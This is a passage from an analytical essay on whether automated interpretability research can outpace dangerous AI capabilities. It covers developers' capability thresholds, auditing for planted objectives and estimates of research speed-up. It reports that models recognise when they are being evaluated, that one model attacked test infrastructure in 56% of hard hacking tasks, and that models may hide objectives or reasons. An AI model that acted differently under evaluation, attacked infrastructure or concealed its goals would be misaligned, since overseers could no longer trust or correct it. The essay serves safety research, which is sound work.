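One can compare the two lists by matching each danger with the kind of interpretability that would help most against it. A developer worried about a model's biological knowledge needs to find where the model represents that knowledge and check what the representation does. OpenAI acknowledges that a model with Astra's cyber skills could cause harm without a malicious user if it had an undesired objective. Auditors therefore need to be able to expose such objectives. If AI does much of the research that produces new models, people will need trustworthy studies of those models faster than they can write the studies themselves.

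| Dangerous capability | Date reached | Matching interpretability level | Status | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of those below | July 2025 onwards | Labelling features | October 2024 | Interpretability |
| Biology: High (OpenAI), CB-1 (Anthropic) | July 2025, spring 2026 | Finding and confirming a feature | Partly reached | Capability |
| Cyber: High (OpenAI) | February 2026 | Finding and confirming a feature | Partly reached | Capability |
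| Cyber: Critical (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Reliably exposing a planted objective | Not reached | Capability |
| Doubled pace of AI progress (Anthropic) | November 2026, from expected models | Studies that experts accept | Not reached | Capability |
| Novel weapons: CB-2 (Anthropic) | Not reached | Finding and confirming a feature | Partly reached | Open |
| Full automation of AI research | Not reached | Studies that experts accept | Not reached | Open |

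Other pairings would not change the result much. Agents have fully reached only the labelling level, so any other level comes after every threshold that developers have already declared.

Part of the reason may be that cyber skills are easier to train and demonstrate than auditing skills. An exploit either runs or fails, so a model can try many times and get a clear signal each time. An agent that guesses at another model's hidden objective gets no such signal. A few working attacks on hardened systems are also strong evidence that a model is dangerous, while a few successful audits do not show that auditing is reliable.

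### Amodei's target for 2027

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that interpretability was in a race with model intelligence. He set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His longer-term aim is an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would be highly likely to find a wide range of faults, including deception and power-seeking. He would bet strongly on reaching it within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

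Amodei also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If so, the MRI would come at least three years too late. He proposed to close the gap by putting more researchers on interpretability, requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and restricting chip exports to China. He thought the export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability. Even a two-year lead would be shorter than the three-year gap, so his plan also depends on interpretability speeding up or powerful AI arriving later than his earliest date.

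The 2027 goal is more modest than the MRI, and Anthropic still has time to meet it. The best tools in AuditBench succeed in more than half of runs, so one could argue that agents already find "most" problems, although those problems were planted and one of the best tools doesn't use the target model's internals.

It would also be hard to tell whether Anthropic had met the goal, because nobody can count the problems a method misses in a released model. A more practical version would specify a set of private test models and a success rate in advance.

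Newer models make the goal more important and harder to test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. It uses interpretability as one source of evidence, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. This is reasonable because interpretability methods sometimes find problems but can't yet rule them out.

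### Whether automated research will close the gap

A more optimistic argument is that AI is quickly taking over AI research, and interpretability should speed up too because it is AI research done mostly with code. But this only puts interpretability ahead if it speeds up more than capabilities research does.

AI companies have published several measures of the speed-up. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. By November, Claude was writing 90% of the company's code, according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026).

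METR's investigation of Anthropic measured both activity and progress in capabilities. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but that benchmark scores had grown only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people may be counting work they would not otherwise have done. Still, this suggests that large gains in output can produce much smaller gains in research progress.

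OpenAI's main public measure is its target of having an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment. OpenAI reports "strong progress" towards it.

Outsiders cannot fully check Anthropic's evidence. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check but argued that publishing the details could help others go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI is speeding up research but thought it "hard to say exactly how much".

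Even if the 1.9 is accurate, it gives little support to the optimistic argument, because it measures progress in the models' capabilities, which interpretability has to keep up with. There appears to be no comparable figure for interpretability. If interpretability has been on Amodei's 2025 schedule so far and moves 1.9 times as fast from November 2026, his MRI would arrive between autumn 2028 and spring 2031. Dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner. thezvi reads METR's results as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, AI systems could fully take over AI research in less than a year. METR itself reported that people remained in control of the research, and thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could automate all of it.

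Interpretability might also benefit less from AI agents than other research does. According to the METR findings that thezvi quotes, Mythos 5.2 solves most of an internal benchmark of research tasks representing about a month of unpublished academic work. But agents progress fastest when a program can score their attempts, and a program usually can't score an explanation of a real model. If developers find good automatic tests of explanations, interpretability should benefit much more from the same agents.

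### Doubts about full reverse engineering

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, no longer thinks that interpretability is the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards on powerful systems. He and his colleagues doubt that researchers will fully reverse-engineer large models in time. They favour using partial understanding as one safeguard among several, partly because current methods leave some of a model's activity unexplained, so failing to find deception does not show that it is absent.

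The size of the task might seem to be the main obstacle. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet but thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On that estimate, researchers had found at most about 3% of them. But labelling is cheap. At the 2024 prices that EleutherAI calculated for GPT-4o mini, explaining a billion features and scoring each explanation with one test would cost

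1,000 × ($160 + $125) = $285,000

not counting the cost of finding the features. An agent that experiments on each feature is far more expensive. At the $0.39 to $1.70 per feature that Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost, a billion features would take between $390 million and $1.7 billion. A large developer could afford this for one important model, and prices may fall.

Money would not solve the other problems, though. Experts in Kim and colleagues' study found no coherent pattern in more than 40% of one autoencoder's features. Even a complete list of labels would not explain how the features work together. Agents have explained individual circuits in small or older models with mixed success, but nobody has shown an agent explaining most of what a recent large model does. Such a result would count against Nanda's doubts.

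The doubts are compatible with Amodei's 2027 goal, because finding a fault requires much less than understanding the whole model. For example, OpenAI added classifiers that read GPT-5.6's activations to detect requests for cyber abuse, and these don't require anyone to explain the mechanism. The claim that a model has no serious faults is much stronger, and supporting it may require something close to the complete account that Nanda doubts will come in time.

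OpenAI's decision to release Astra did not depend on such an account. The alignment tests in *Path to Astra* measure behaviour. In one, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol took that chance 56% of the time, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if auditors could also tell whether Astra had recognised that it was being tested.

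### What follows from shared progress

Better language models generally make better interpretability agents, although the rank correlation of 0.8 between agent performance and general ability in SAEScientist-Bench comes from only four models. The same improvements also bring models closer to the danger thresholds, so whether automated interpretability arrives first depends on whether it requires less ability than dangerous capability does.

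Suppose that general ability is a single number that grows by r points a year. A dangerous capability appears at D points, and agents can do some interpretability task at I points. Better tools lower that requirement by b points, and people need c years to check the method and put it into use. Interpretability is then ahead by

lead = (D − I + b)/r − c

years, with a negative number meaning that it is behind. If D − I + b is 15 points, r is 15 points a year and c is half a year, interpretability arrives six months early. If progress doubles to 30 points a year, the lead disappears, because models cover the 15 points in six months and checking takes just as long as before.

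Suppose instead that the interpretability task requires more ability than the danger does, even with better tools, so that D − I + b is negative. Faster progress then shortens the delay in years but can still make the situation worse. By the time the method is in use, models have passed the danger threshold by

I − b − D + rc

points. Faster growth increases this number as long as checking takes any time at all. The method would then have to work on models further beyond the ones that first raised the concern.

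Real abilities can't be reduced to one number, and the model also leaves out the possibility that I rises as AI models improve, since a more capable target may be larger, recognise tests more often or conceal its reasons better. On the other hand, some dangerous capabilities may depend on research judgement, the same skill that interpretability agents lack. Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2 partly because of poor judgement about which ideas were new and which details mattered, and the agents' research papers failed because of poor judgement about which experiments to run. Better research judgement could therefore bring models closer to both open levels at about the same time.

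Developers can help automated interpretability arrive before dangerous capability by building interpretability tools that do little for dangerous capabilities. The evidence that this works is fairly good. On AuditBench, scaffolding one tool raised the agent's success rate by more than 20 percentage points with the same small model. An explainer that He and colleagues trained from an open model wrote better descriptions of features than GPT-5 did, by their main measure. Such gains may shrink as general models improve enough not to need the scaffold or special training, so researchers would have to keep producing new ones.

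Spending on more people to check results and on test models with known answers can also reduce c. The remaining option is to slow capabilities. In late November, Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. The company also moved dozens of employees from model development to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards. If interpretability research continues during a delay, it gains about that much time on Anthropic's own models. Six weeks is short compared with the years in Amodei's forecast, and the delay does not bind other developers.
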